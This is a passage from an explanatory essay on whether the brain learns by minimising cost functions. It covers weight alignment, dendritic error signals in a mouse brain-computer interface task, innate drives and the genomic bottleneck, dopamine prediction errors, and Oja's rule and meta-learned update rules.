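A better solution would be for the backward connections to learn the right strengths. *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment* (Guerguiev, Kording and Richards, 2019) showed that neurons communicating by spikes (brief electrical pulses) can do this. However, the method needs separate periods in which the neurons receive special stimulation.

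Gierlich and colleagues' method can run while the network learns its task. Suppose neurons A and B connect to each other, and the connection from A to B is stronger. When A fires, B tends to fire soon afterwards. When B fires, A responds less often and later. Both synapses are exposed to the same spikes, so the timing of those spikes contains information about which connection is stronger. Under the new rule, a synapse weakens when its sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and strengthens when it fires just after.

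On average, the stronger connection therefore weakens and the weaker one strengthens until they are equal. If they start at 0.8 and 0.2 and learn at the same rate, both end up at 0.5. If only the backward connection follows the rule, it comes to match the strength of the forward one, which can still learn the task. The method relies on neurons firing somewhat randomly, because otherwise weak connections might barely affect when neurons fire.

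In the chain of two neurons, this worked as well as copying the weights. On three sets of images, a deeper network was most accurate with backpropagation and least accurate with random feedback. The new rule came in between, slightly ahead of two other alignment methods. The image test was favourable to the new rule, though, because ordinary gradient descent trained the forward weights, and a separate spiking network aligned the backward weights of only the last three layers, between passes through the data. In the University of Bern's press release *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026), Mihai Petrovici, who leads the research group, says the aim is not to replace backpropagation on conventional computers.

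*Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (2026) also relies on noise. Its method estimates each forward weight from how random fluctuations in one layer correlate with fluctuations in the next. If a neuron's activity tends to rise by 2 when its input happens to rise by 1, the estimated weight is 2, and the network can use that estimate to pass errors back.

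### Keeping activity and error apart

Alignment methods don't solve the problem of timing. In *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?*, Bacvanski, Ziyin and Poggio (2025) studied random feedback in a model where activity, errors and connections all change continuously. The model still learned when the error was moderately delayed, but failed to learn when the error reached a synapse after the activity there had ended.

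A neuron's shape may let it keep its activity and its error in different places at the same time, with no need for separate phases. Neurons receive most of their input on branches called dendrites. In the cortex, pyramidal neurons have short dendrites around the cell body and a long one that rises towards the brain's surface and branches again. Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026) explain in *Local processors* that input from the senses arrives mainly on the short dendrites, and feedback from other brain areas mainly on the far branches of the long one.

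Von Hünerbein and colleagues describe a model of this kind that Sacramento and colleagues proposed in 2018. A neuron in a higher area sends its activity down to the dendrite of a lower neuron, where a local inhibitory neuron subtracts a prediction of that activity. Suppose the higher neuron's activity is 4 and the inhibitory neuron subtracts 4, so nothing is left. If a teaching signal then raises the higher neuron's activity to 4.2, the remaining 0.2 is an error signal, which the lower neuron can use to adjust its synapses. The model's weakness is that the subtraction has to be very accurate. The input also has to change very slowly, unless neurons can make up for their delays by responding to where their input is heading.

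All these models show how a brain could do something like backpropagation. To find out whether it does, researchers have to look for feedback that differs between neurons according to what each contributes.

### A task in which every neuron's role is known

Nobody knows what each neuron contributes to an ordinary skill. The *Nature* study's first author, Valerio Francioni, told MIT that recording someone's brain during piano lessons would show which changes accompany learning, but not which neurons to change to make that person a better pianist.

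Francioni, Tang and colleagues designed a task and trained six mice to do it, as they report in the 2025 preprint *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*. The mice had to rotate a striped image on a screen towards a target angle. To control the image, the researchers chose two groups of four or five pyramidal neurons in each mouse, here called the plus group and the minus group. A computer measured the average activity of each group and rotated the image according to the difference. Activity in the plus group turned the image towards the target, and activity in the minus group turned it away. When the image reached the target, the mouse received a sugary reward.

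The cost function here is the angle between the image and the target, and its slopes are easy to find. With four neurons in each group, one extra unit of activity in a plus neuron raises the difference between the group averages by 0.25, while the same increase in a minus neuron lowers it by that amount. Other neurons have no direct effect.

The neurons were in layer 5 of the retrosplenial cortex, an area the researchers chose partly because their microscope could reach it. A fluorescent protein showed when each neuron was active. Because the two groups were intermingled and about equally active on the first day, a mouse could not succeed just by making the whole area more active. Over the following days, the mice earned rewards more often and faster. On average, the plus neurons kept their activity while the minus neurons became quieter. MIT's account of the *Nature* version gives the same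 total of eight to ten neurons per mouse and says the mice learned within a week.

### Opposite signals in the two groups

Francioni and colleagues recorded each neuron at two points on its long dendrite. They used the point near the cell body as a proxy for the cell body itself, and the other point was further out. A burst of activity usually appears at both points, but not always in the same proportion. For each neuron, they fitted a straight line that predicts the size of the signal at the outer point from that of the cell-body signal.

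The residual is the part of the dendritic signal that the cell body's activity doesn't explain. Suppose the line predicts a dendritic signal of 8 when the cell body's signal is 10. The residual is +2 if the actual dendritic signal is 10, and −2 if it is 6. Anaesthesia, which reduces feedback from other areas, lowered the residuals, as expected if they partly reflect that feedback.

The team then tested whether the residuals carried information or were just noise. The preprint gives these accuracies:

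| What a program predicted | What it used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a dendritic signal would be larger or smaller than expected | Activity of the surrounding neurons in the two seconds before | 61% |
| Whether the mouse had just received a reward | Residuals in the two seconds after the outcome | 63% |
| Whether the mouse was about to succeed | Residuals in the two seconds before the outcome | 57% |

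All three results are only slightly better than chance. The 61% result, compared with 50% for guessing, applies only to the roughly 20% of 466 neurons that showed a significant relationship. The residuals therefore contain information about the task, but these programs could extract only a little of it.

The comparison between the groups is more convincing. In plus neurons, the dendritic signals were relatively large while the image was moving towards the target and relatively small while it was moving away. In minus neurons, the pattern was reversed. A single signal broadcast to all the neurons would have affected both groups in the same way. This difference between the groups appeared in all six mice, which would happen about once in 64 times if either direction were equally likely in each mouse. It also held when the researchers considered only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active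 in both situations, so it wasn't simply a side effect of how the neurons drove the image. The signals also predicted how the neurons' activity changed as the mice learned.

To test whether learning depends on these signals, Francioni and colleagues used light to activate inhibitory neurons in the top layer of the cortex, which suppress the far dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared and learning suffered. MIT describes the result more strongly, saying that the mice failed to learn the task.

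### How close this comes to backpropagation

Unlike the signals in standard backpropagation, the signals in the mice tracked changes in the error, not the error itself. Suppose the image is 40 degrees from the target and getting closer. Backpropagation would send a strong signal to increase the plus neurons' activity because the error is still large. If the image were 10 degrees away but moving in the wrong direction, backpropagation's signal would be weaker but have the same sign. In the mice, the sign depended on whether the error was growing or shrinking.

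The experiment also did not test the part of credit assignment that makes backpropagation so useful, which is working out the slopes for neurons many steps before the output. The selected neurons controlled the image directly, like the output units of a network. There is a hint of something similar in the data, because some neurons outside both groups, whose activity was correlated with that of one of the groups, received plus-like or minus-like signals. Backpropagation would send such signals to neurons that help drive the plus or minus neurons. But correlated neurons may just share the same inputs, in which case the signals would not depend on what each neuron contributes.

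Dust finds a separate slope for each unit without a backward pass, so feedback that differs between neurons doesn't have to come from one. Francioni and colleagues don't know where the dendritic signals come from. They consider input from higher areas of the cortex, chemical signals such as dopamine, and local interactions between neurons.

The experimenters also don't know whether the signals change any synapses. The signals might instead help the mouse control the image from moment to moment. The inhibition experiment doesn't settle this, because activating the inhibitory neurons also made the pyramidal neurons active less often, which may have made the task harder to perform as well as harder to learn.

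The result counts against the view that the brain can send only one global signal to all its neurons. It is much weaker evidence about whether the brain has a cost function of its own. The researchers set the cost function in this task, and the mouse encountered it only through the moving image and the rewards. Its brain may have been pursuing sugar, a predictable image or something else that happened to favour the same changes.

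### Whether errors have their own neurons

Theories of backpropagation in the cortex differ on how neurons represent errors. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, propose that some neurons specialise in representing errors. In the two-weight example, one set of neurons would pass the values 2 and 4 forward, and another would pass the errors −4 and −8 back.

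Max and colleagues place the error neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, where experiments have found neurons that respond to a mismatch between what an animal expects and what happens. The neurons that represent the world are in layer 5. Each layer 5 neuron receives signals from other areas in one compartment and the local error in another, and adjusts its synapses continuously, without phases. The two populations don't have to match one to one.

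Max and colleagues' model uses connections based on those in the macaque visual cortex and can pass errors through many areas. In their simulations, earlier models that calculate errors by subtraction in the dendrites did not scale beyond two areas. Their own model still needs suitable backward connections, so it depends on a solution to the weight transport problem.

Max and colleagues say that one version, in which errors and other signals both arrive at the far dendrites, fits Francioni and colleagues' results. Looking for the error neurons themselves would be a stronger test. Von Hünerbein and colleagues point out that these neurons should stop firing once an animal has learned a task, while the layer 5 neurons stay active. They add that nobody has yet confirmed that explicit error signals travel through several areas of the cortex.

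O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, doubts that the cortex separates errors from other signals so strictly, because its neurons are so densely interconnected. In his theory, the error is a change in a neuron's activity over about a fifth of a second. The network settles on a prediction in the first half of that time, and then the actual outcome arrives and shifts the activity. In the two-weight example, the output neuron's activity might settle at 4, the prediction, and rise to 6 when the outcome arrives. The backward connection then raises the middle neuron's activity too, say from 2 to 2.4. This rise of 0.4 is proportional to the slope of −8 that backpropagation calculates, with the sign reversed.

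O'Reilly thinks this alternation comes from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. Some of its cells receive many ordinary inputs from higher areas, which produce the prediction. They also receive a few very strong inputs from lower areas, which fire in bursts and briefly impose the outcome.

For this to work, a synapse has to respond to a rise or fall in activity. O'Reilly suggests that it compares a fast and a slow running average, using two competing enzymes, one that strengthens the synapse and one that weakens it. If activity goes from 25 to 50 spikes per second, the fast average might reach 48 while the slow one is still at 40. This difference is positive, so the synapse strengthens. If activity falls, the difference is negative and the synapse weakens.

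Jang and colleagues tested this prediction in 2026 on neurons outside a living animal. They stimulated both the sending and the receiving neuron at 25 or 50 pulses per second for a tenth of a second, then at the same or the other rate for another tenth. After ten repetitions, going from 25 to 50 had strengthened the synapse and going from 50 to 25 had weakened it. Neither constant rate produced a net change. This is hard to reconcile with the common view that synapses strengthen when both neurons are very active, because the constant rate of 50 involved the most activity.

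The experiment is good evidence that a synapse can respond to a change in activity. Because the researchers imposed the activity, the experiment doesn't show that such changes represent errors in a living brain. O'Reilly's claim that no other theory is adequate goes beyond this evidence. The claim rests partly on the argument that the cortex must use something close to backpropagation because no other method has trained comparably powerful artificial networks. But engineers may not have found every method that works.

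Francioni and colleagues' finding about changes in error does not directly support O'Reilly's theory, because the mice's dendritic signals reflected a change in the error, whereas in his theory a change in activity represents the error itself. The researchers also averaged the error over two-second windows, about ten times as long as one of his cycles, so they were unlikely to see whether activity switches between prediction and outcome. O'Reilly also describes another, faster kind of learning in layer 5 neurons, which depends on signals in their far dendrites. Francioni and colleagues recorded from that type of neuron, so their results might reflect this faster learning rather than the kind that his theory compares to backpropagation.

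### Different learning rules within one neuron

Most of these theories focus on one rule for changing the forward connections. In *Science* in April 2025, William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama reported that the synapses of a single neuron follow several rules. They tracked individual synapses and the neurons' activity while mice learned a new behaviour. The rules differed between regions of the same neuron, which surprised the researchers, according to UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*. Komiyama believes that this fundamentally changes how scientists understand credit assignment in the brain.

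This differs from standard deep learning, where a network usually applies the same rule to all its weights, but it isn't evidence against gradients. A brain that approximated backpropagation would probably need several rules. In Gierlich and colleagues' model, for example, forward synapses learn from errors, backward synapses learn to match the forward ones, and a neuron can receive both kinds. Different rules could also serve different goals rather than a shared one.

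Wright and colleagues could observe how synapses changed but didn't know which changes would improve the behaviour. Francioni and colleagues knew what each selected neuron should do but didn't know how its synapses changed. Measuring the connections of neurons during a task in which each neuron has a known role could show whether the changes follow the slope of the cost. The task can be as simple as the one in *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, where the activity of a single neuron controlled the speed of the port that delivered the reward. Across 78 sessions with 10 mice, performance improved within the first 40 trials, which typically took about seven minutes.

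## Innate drives: the brain as a system with many cost functions

Francioni and colleagues decided what counted as an error for their mice. Nobody does this for a mouse in the wild, so if its brain learns by lowering a cost, the cost must come from inside the animal. One proposal is that evolution built many cost functions into the brain. Its supporters think deep learning is right to use cost functions but uses too few and makes them too simple.

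### Three hypotheses about the brain

Marblestone and colleagues set out this view in 2016 as three hypotheses. The first two are that the brain optimises cost functions and that these differ between brain areas and change with age. For example, one area might reduce errors in movement while another reduces surprise at what the animal sees. The third is that this learning happens inside specialised structures, such as short-term memory stores, that suit the problems an animal faces.

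They recognised that the first hypothesis could be empty, since many processes can be described as optimisation. Physicists, for example, describe a thrown ball as minimising a quantity called the action. So they made two more specific claims: that the brain can adjust each neuron according to its contribution to an overall result, and that it has mechanisms for specifying which result to pursue. The neuron-specific signals in Francioni's mice bear only on the first of these claims.

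Cost functions that change over time could also explain how animals learn so much from so little experience. A general learning method might pick up many patterns, but not necessarily the ones an animal needs, or in a useful order. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that a brain area might first learn to find faces from a crude cue, such as two dots above a line. Signals from areas concerned with social rewards could then train it to tell facial expressions apart.

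Marblestone told Patel in 2025 that he still has a "personal hunch" that researchers have neglected the brain's evolved cost functions. He compares them to a long computer program that sets a curriculum for each part of the brain. The cortex may also have one very general task of predicting any part of its input from any other part. For instance, it could predict a sound from a sight, or predict that a muscle is about to tense. Learning to fill in gaps brought the BabyLM models little benefit, but they had only one kind of input and no innate drives.

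### What fits into a genome

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares how much information the genome can hold with how much it would take to specify the brain's wiring. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 100 trillion connections. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need at least 3.7 million billion bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

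Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. A worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections doesn't have this problem, but a mammal's genome can only contain rules for wiring the brain. These rules can be short. For example, "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size.

Zador and Marblestone disagree about how evolution used the genome's limited space. Zador emphasises wiring that produces behaviour with little or no learning. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' burrow. Marblestone thinks evolution put much of the information into cost functions, which can be compact. Patel suggested imagining a thousand of them, each a single line of code. At 100 characters per line, they would fill about a hundredth of one percent of the genome. But a line such as "flinch at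 spiders" is short only if something already detects spiders, and the genome has to encode that detector too. Marblestone accepts this and expects a good deal of the genome to be devoted to such detectors.

Wiring can also be compressed. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) gave every neuron in a network a binary label. A much smaller network, representing the genome, takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of their connection. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network on a task, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, and restarted the large one from the reproduced connections.

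The small network used about 2,000 numbers to generate a network of 600,000 connections, which recognised 94% of handwritten digits before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) likewise found much more compressible solutions to two other tasks with no loss of performance.

The size argument therefore rules out a complete wiring list, but it doesn't show that evolution relied on cost functions instead. Shuvaev and colleagues did find one result that leaves room for Marblestone's view. On a harder image task, the compressed networks started out better but then learned no faster than others that had reached the same level. If something in the genome helps people learn from far less data than language models need, this kind of head start may not be enough to explain it. (The compression in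 the digit experiment was also only about 300-fold, far short of 600,000.)

### How a crude detector could train a learned concept

Evolution could plausibly build a reflex that makes people flinch at small, dark, skittering things. But people also shudder when they hear the words "there's a spider on your back". No gene can connect the flinch to the neurons that represent the word "spider", because those neurons take on that meaning only through learning.

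In *Two subsystems*, part of his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, proposes dividing the brain into a Steering Subsystem and a Learning Subsystem. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, makes up less than 10% of the brain, and contains innate reactions and drives. The learning part includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and produces nothing useful until experience has shaped it. The steering part has its own simple senses. In mice, for example, a dark shape expanding overhead triggers an innate circuit for running away.

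Byrnes explains in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* how the steering part could train the learning part to fear spiders:

1. A spider skitters past, and an innate detector triggers a flinch and a faster heartbeat. The detector is crude, so it also responds to centipedes and misses a spider that sits still.
2. The same reaction draws attention to the spider, so the cortex is mostly representing the spider at that moment.
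3. A group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, receives signals from many parts of the cortex and learns to predict the reaction a fraction of a second before it happens.
4. The actual reaction shows whether the prediction was right. Inputs that helped to predict it become stronger, and misleading ones become weaker.
5. Later, somebody mentions a spider. The detector has nothing to respond to, but the cortex's spider neurons are active, so the predictor sets off a milder version of the reaction.

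Suppose the predictor adds up the strengths of all the active concepts, which start at 0, and the full reaction counts as 1. When a spider drops onto an exercise bike in a basement, the prediction is 0, so the error is 1. If each active concept changes by 0.2 times the error, "spider", "bike" and "basement" all rise to 0.2. The next day the bike is in the basement without a spider. The prediction is 0.4 and the error is −0.4, so "bike" and "basement" fall to 0.12. A spider in the garden then raises "spider" to 0.36. After many such experiences, "spider" alone predicts most of the reaction.

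This rule is gradient descent on half the squared prediction error. It doesn't need backpropagation because there is only one layer of adjustable connections. Each predictor therefore has its own cost function, and Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of predictors, for reactions such as crying, laughing or tasting salt. He points out in *The short-term predictor* that they can learn faster than a system that relies on rewards, because the innate reaction provides the correct prediction, not just a signal that they did badly.

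A reader objected that nobody becomes afraid of exercise bikes after finding a spider on one. Byrnes replied that people do become slightly wary of them, but the effect is usually too weak to notice and fades after a few uneventful encounters. The same happens in the example above. But this makes the theory hard to test against everyday experience, because an effect too weak to notice looks the same as no effect.

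Social feelings are a harder case. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed when he makes a mistake in front of a scientist he admires, even though evolution could not have prepared his brain for scientists. Byrnes suggests that some predictors learn from a person's own feelings and then respond to the same emotional concepts when that person thinks about someone else. Because the person isn't having the feeling directly at those moments, the predictors would gradually unlearn the link unless learning switched off. Byrnes is confident about the crude detectors and the predictors, but he calls his accounts of particular social instincts much more speculative.

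### Chicks, songbirds and unusual cells

Newly hatched chicks and ducklings learn to recognise and follow their mother, which biologists call imprinting. Marblestone and colleagues use imprinting as an example of how learning one thing can make further learning possible. Once a duckling has memorised its parent, it can use that memory to set itself targets that help it learn skills such as foraging.

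In the 1980s, Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn showed that imprinting in chicks has two separate parts. Chicks raised in the dark, with nothing to imprint on, still came to prefer a stuffed hen to an artificial object, and a head and neck were enough to attract them. Damage to one region of the forebrain removed chicks' preference for an object they had learned to follow, but not their preference for hen-like shapes. This fits Byrnes's combination of a crude innate detector and a separate learner. It doesn't show that the learner lowers a cost function, because a chick might just memorise whatever it sees when the detector is active. In *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list*, Byrnes calls his ideas about imprinting speculative and says he has mostly not looked into the existing research.

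Songbirds are better evidence for a cost function inside the brain. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone describes how a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its neurons release dopamine, a chemical that influences learning, and their firing depends on how closely a note matches the memorised version. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. So the bird's brain compares its own output with a learned target, and the drive to match that target is innate.

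Marblestone also cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He would expect this if evolution had produced a lot of specific innate wiring there, because such wiring probably requires cells that can recognise one another by their surface molecules. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, so many of these cell types may have nothing to do with training the cortex.

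### Dopamine as a prediction error

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. If a light regularly came on before the juice, the neurons began to fire at the light and stopped firing at the juice. If the juice then didn't arrive, they fired less than usual. These changes look like the error in temporal-difference learning.

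The error is the reward just received, plus the new prediction of future reward, minus the old prediction. Suppose the juice is worth 1, the reward predicted from the light starts at 0, and each prediction moves halfway towards the correct value.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due | New prediction from the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
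| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4, no juice | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

The prediction from the light is a simple value function, an estimate of the reward still to come. In *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, Byrnes proposes that the brain could make longer-term forecasts, such as "I'm likely to eat in the next 10 minutes", by adding a feedback loop to one of his predictors. As we saw in the first section, temporal-difference learning doesn't generally follow a gradient. A brain could therefore have a built-in reward, which acts as a cost function with the sign reversed, without learning by gradient descent.

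*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong et al., 2022) challenged this account of dopamine, arguing that animals work backwards from an important event to find what usually comes before it. Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones and gets 20 drops of sugar water, each right after a tone. Sugar follows only 20% of the tones, but a tone comes before every drop. When Jeong and colleagues gave mice sugar water at random times, the dopamine response to each drop grew with experience. A simple prediction-error model doesn't predict this increase, because the mice never learned to anticipate the drops.

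Such a model's predictions depend on assumptions about how the animal divides up its experience, so it may be possible to adapt the model to these results. Even if Jeong and colleagues are right, something still has to mark sugar as important in the first place. Their findings therefore challenge the idea that dopamine trains a value function more than they challenge the idea of innate drives.

Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal that doesn't reflect reward. When mice chose left or right after a sound, dopamine at the back of the striatum reflected how unexpected their own movement was. If the predicted strength of turning left after a certain sound is 0.6 and the mouse turns left, the error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, whether or not it gets a reward. Such a signal could build habits by reinforcing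 whatever the animal often does, while reward signals elsewhere in the striatum guide which actions it repeats. These results count against the idea that dopamine is a single reward signal, but fit the idea of many separate teaching signals. Flies also have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the area where they learn associations.

### Emotions as a value function

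Sutskever told Patel about a man whose brain damage had taken away his emotions. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions adjust the human value function in a way that evolution hardcoded. He thinks emotions are useful in many situations, including ones our ancestors never met, because they are simple. He also thinks there are exceptions, such as hunger, which is a poor guide when food is plentiful.

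In Byrnes's scheme, innate circuits supply the pain or pleasure, and one of the predictors, the value function, learns to estimate how good or bad a thought is overall. The pain of a burn would then be a negative reward signal, while the dread of touching a hot stove would come from the value function.

The case doesn't fit easily with Sutskever's remark that a value function only makes learning faster, because the man's problem was making decisions, not learning slowly. A value function could explain this if the brain also uses it to compare options before acting, since without it no pair of socks would seem better than any other. But this is one patient, whom Sutskever recalled from his reading, and the damage may have affected more than emotion.

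### Whether the brain maximises reward at all

Some researchers reject the idea that animals maximise a reward. Eli Sennesh argued against it in a series of debates on reinforcement learning at UC Berkeley's Redwood Center. According to Sensorimotor AI's account of the final session, he thinks it is a mistake to treat reward as a real quantity in living things.

His argument starts from a theorem in economics. If someone's choices are consistent enough, we can assign a number to each option so that the person acts as if they were maximising that number. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, for example, chooses as if tea were worth 3, coffee 2 and water 1. The same numbers would describe a person who calculates pleasure and a person who follows a list of habits, so we can't use them to infer how either person's brain works. The theorem also doesn't explain how to find the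 numbers in a brain.

Adam Lowet replied that building value functions has been astonishingly successful in engineering and helps explain how animals learn as well as what they choose. Sennesh accepted the engineering success but wanted quantities with physical units, such as a foraging animal's estimate of how much energy it gains per minute. When the moderator, Hadi Vafaii, pointed out that this sounds like a value function, Sennesh cheerfully admitted to hypocrisy. He objects to an abstract reward that nobody can measure, so he accepts a thermostat that minimises its squared error in degrees.

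Sennesh's argument is strong against a reward function that researchers infer entirely from behaviour, but much weaker against Byrnes's predictors, because a flinch is measurable and the predictor's error is the difference between the predicted flinch and the actual one. The difference between the note a songbird sings and the one it memorised is also measurable. Both errors would be real cost functions even if no single reward governed the whole animal.

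Most of the debaters guessed that standard reinforcement learning explains only 10 to 20% of animal behaviour. Lowet, who defends it, noted that the basal ganglia, the structures most closely associated with it, take up only 1.5% of the human brain, but their size is weak evidence because a small structure could train a much larger one. Tom Ringstrom gave a better reason for doubt when he argued that reinforcement learning has no chance of explaining how someone decides to move to a new city and start a new career, because that person has to invent a goal.

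Vafaii suggested that all the debaters might agree that brains minimise prediction errors of some kind. Sennesh dismissed this as trivial, because one can describe any stable system as descending some function. The theorem by Shoji and colleagues has the same weakness. Anne Collins doubted that a single principle exists, given how haphazardly evolution built the brain.

### How an experiment could tell the difference

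Lowet acknowledged that nobody has yet designed an experiment to answer Sennesh's questions in animals. Laboratory tasks usually don't address them, because the experimenter chooses the animal's goal in advance, for example by training a monkey to look left or right for juice.

Byrnes's proposal is easier to test. He suggests finding an innate detector, such as one for faces, and tracing which cells it signals. Researchers could do the same for the mouse's detector of expanding shadows, then block the signal that the innate reaction sends to the predictor while the mouse learns that a tone comes before a shadow. If Byrnes is right, the mouse should learn that the two go together but not become afraid of the tone. If researchers instead replaced the signal with one from a different innate reaction, such as salivating, the tone should make the mouse salivate, even though it still comes before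 the shadow.

To test for a single overall reward, researchers would need to let a mouse choose its own goals in an enclosure where it can eat, keep warm, explore or find company. They would record a candidate reward signal for several days and measure how strongly it influences the mouse's later behaviour. They would then move the mouse to a new enclosure and trigger the signal artificially whenever it visits an empty corner. If the signal is a common reward, the earlier measurements should predict how much food, warmth or company the mouse will give up to go there. If the researchers have to invent a new reward function for each enclosure, that would support Sennesh's view. If the signal affects only one kind of behaviour, such as feeding, the mouse more likely has several cost functions.

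## Learning rules that name no cost function, and whether they follow one anyway

If brains have innate drives, evolution supplied their cost functions. A learning rule can also follow a cost function that nobody supplied. Many models of synapses use learning rules whose formulas contain no cost, error or target, and some of these rules lower a cost anyway. Others do so only in a sense too loose to explain much about how they work.

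### Oja's rule

In 1949, Donald Hebb proposed that a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. In the simplest model, a neuron's output is the weighted sum of its inputs, and each weight changes by the product of its input, the output, and a small step size. Under this rule, the weights never stop growing. According to lecture slides from MIT, the sum of their squares grows at a rate of twice the square of the output, which is never negative.

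Oja (1982) solved this by shrinking the weights after every step so that their squares add up to 1. For small steps, this is almost the same as changing each weight by output × (input − output × weight). A synapse can calculate this change from its own input and strength and the activity of the neuron it belongs to.

Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, whose squares add up to 1, and the inputs are 2 and 1. The output is 2. Hebb's rule would change the weights in proportion to 4 and 2, so both would grow. Oja's rule changes them in proportion to 2 × (2 − 1.2) = 1.6 and 2 × (1 − 1.6) = −1.2, so the weight on the stronger input grows and the weight on the weaker input shrinks.

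Suppose the inputs vary independently around zero, with variances of 3 and 1. The output's variance is then 3 × 0.36 + 1 × 0.64 = 1.72. On average, the first weight changes by 3 × 0.6 − 1.72 × 0.6 = 0.768 and the second by 1 × 0.8 − 1.72 × 0.8 = −0.576, each multiplied by the step size. The weights keep changing until they reach 1 and 0. The neuron then passes on only the input that varies most, and its output variance has risen to 3. If the inputs were correlated, the neuron would learn to pass on the combination that varies most, which statisticians call the first principal component.

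The average change in the weights under Oja's rule is not exactly the gradient of any cost function. If it were, the change in the first weight would vary with the second weight at the same rate as the change in the second varies with the first. At one setting of the weights, these rates are −0.96 and −2.88. The average change under Hebb's original rule is a gradient, that of half the output's variance. But Hebb's rule is useless because that variance has no maximum when the weights can grow forever.

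Oja's rule fails the test only because the test allows weights of any length. If their squares must add up to 1, the two weights are a point on a circle. The gradient of the output's variance is (3.6, 1.6), and removing the part that would push the point off the circle leaves (1.536, −1.152), exactly twice Oja's average change. So, on average, the rule moves the weights in the direction along the circle that increases the variance fastest. Bauckhage, Müller and Beaumont call the continuous version "a gradient flow on the unit sphere" in *Solving the Single Unit Oja Flow*. *Stochastic Approximation on Riemannian manifolds* (2017) derives the version for several neurons as a gradient step on a curved space of permitted weights.

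Oja's rule can also be related to a gradient without the circle. The two rates, −0.96 and −2.88, differ by a factor of 3, which is the ratio of the input variances. Multiplying every change in the first weight by 3 makes the rates match at these weights and all others. For weights a and b, the rescaled rule is the gradient of (9a² + b²)/2 − (3a² + b²)²/4. Oja's rule is therefore a natural gradient, and here the same matrix works at all weights.

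### Bidirectional update rules

Oja derived his rule by hand. Sandler, Vladymyrov and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning Bidirectional Update Rules*, had a computer search for rules instead. Each neuron in their networks holds between two and eight numbers, called states, where an ordinary artificial neuron holds one. Learning to recognise an image works like this:

1. Signals travel forward through the layers, and the first state of each neuron in the last layer gives the network's prediction.
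2. The program writes the right answer into the second state of those neurons, as 1 for the correct category and −1 for the others.
3. Signals travel back through the layers under a rule of the same form as the forward one.
4. Each synapse changes according to the states of the neurons at its two ends.

This procedure does not compute gradients or pass them along. All neurons share a small set of numbers, which Sandler and colleagues call the genome, that determines how the states mix and how quickly old values fade. Backpropagation belongs to the same broad family of rules, with two states per neuron, one for the activity and one for the slope.

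Most genomes presumably teach a network nothing, so the program has to search for a good one. It trains a network with some genome for 10 to 50 steps, measures the cross-entropy on images the network hasn't seen, and improves the genome by gradient descent. Only the outer loop, which improves the genome, uses a cost function and its gradient; the inner loop, which trains the network, uses neither. In another experiment, the outer loop worked without a gradient too. An evolutionary algorithm tried 80 genomes at a time and scored them only by accuracy. After 400 rounds, it had found a genome that could teach a network to recognise 84% of handwritten digits in 15 steps.

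A genome found using small images of digits could also train networks on larger digits, letters and pictures of clothing. These networks at first learned much faster than networks trained by gradient descent, but the latter caught up after about 100 steps and kept improving. The search had tested genomes for no more than 50 steps, so its cost function favored rules that learn quickly in a short run, and the search found one.

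Sandler and colleagues then checked whether their rule amounts to gradient descent. They applied the strict test numerically to a network learning a simple logic function, and the rule failed. They also looked for a fixed matrix like the one that lets Oja's rule count as gradient descent, using a network with only five hidden units. Of 265 candidates that worked at one setting of the weights, four also worked at 100 other settings. But none of the four was a valid measure of distance, because each assigned zero distance to some pairs of different weight settings.

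A matrix that varies with the weights might still work, but Sandler and colleagues point out that it can't if the rule ever moves the weights in a closed loop. They left open whether some function falls throughout training. The strict test is little evidence of where a rule came from. This rule exists only because a program minimised a cost, but that cost measured the result at the end of a training run, so the rule didn't have to follow the cost's slope along the way.

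### A circuit that builds its own feedback

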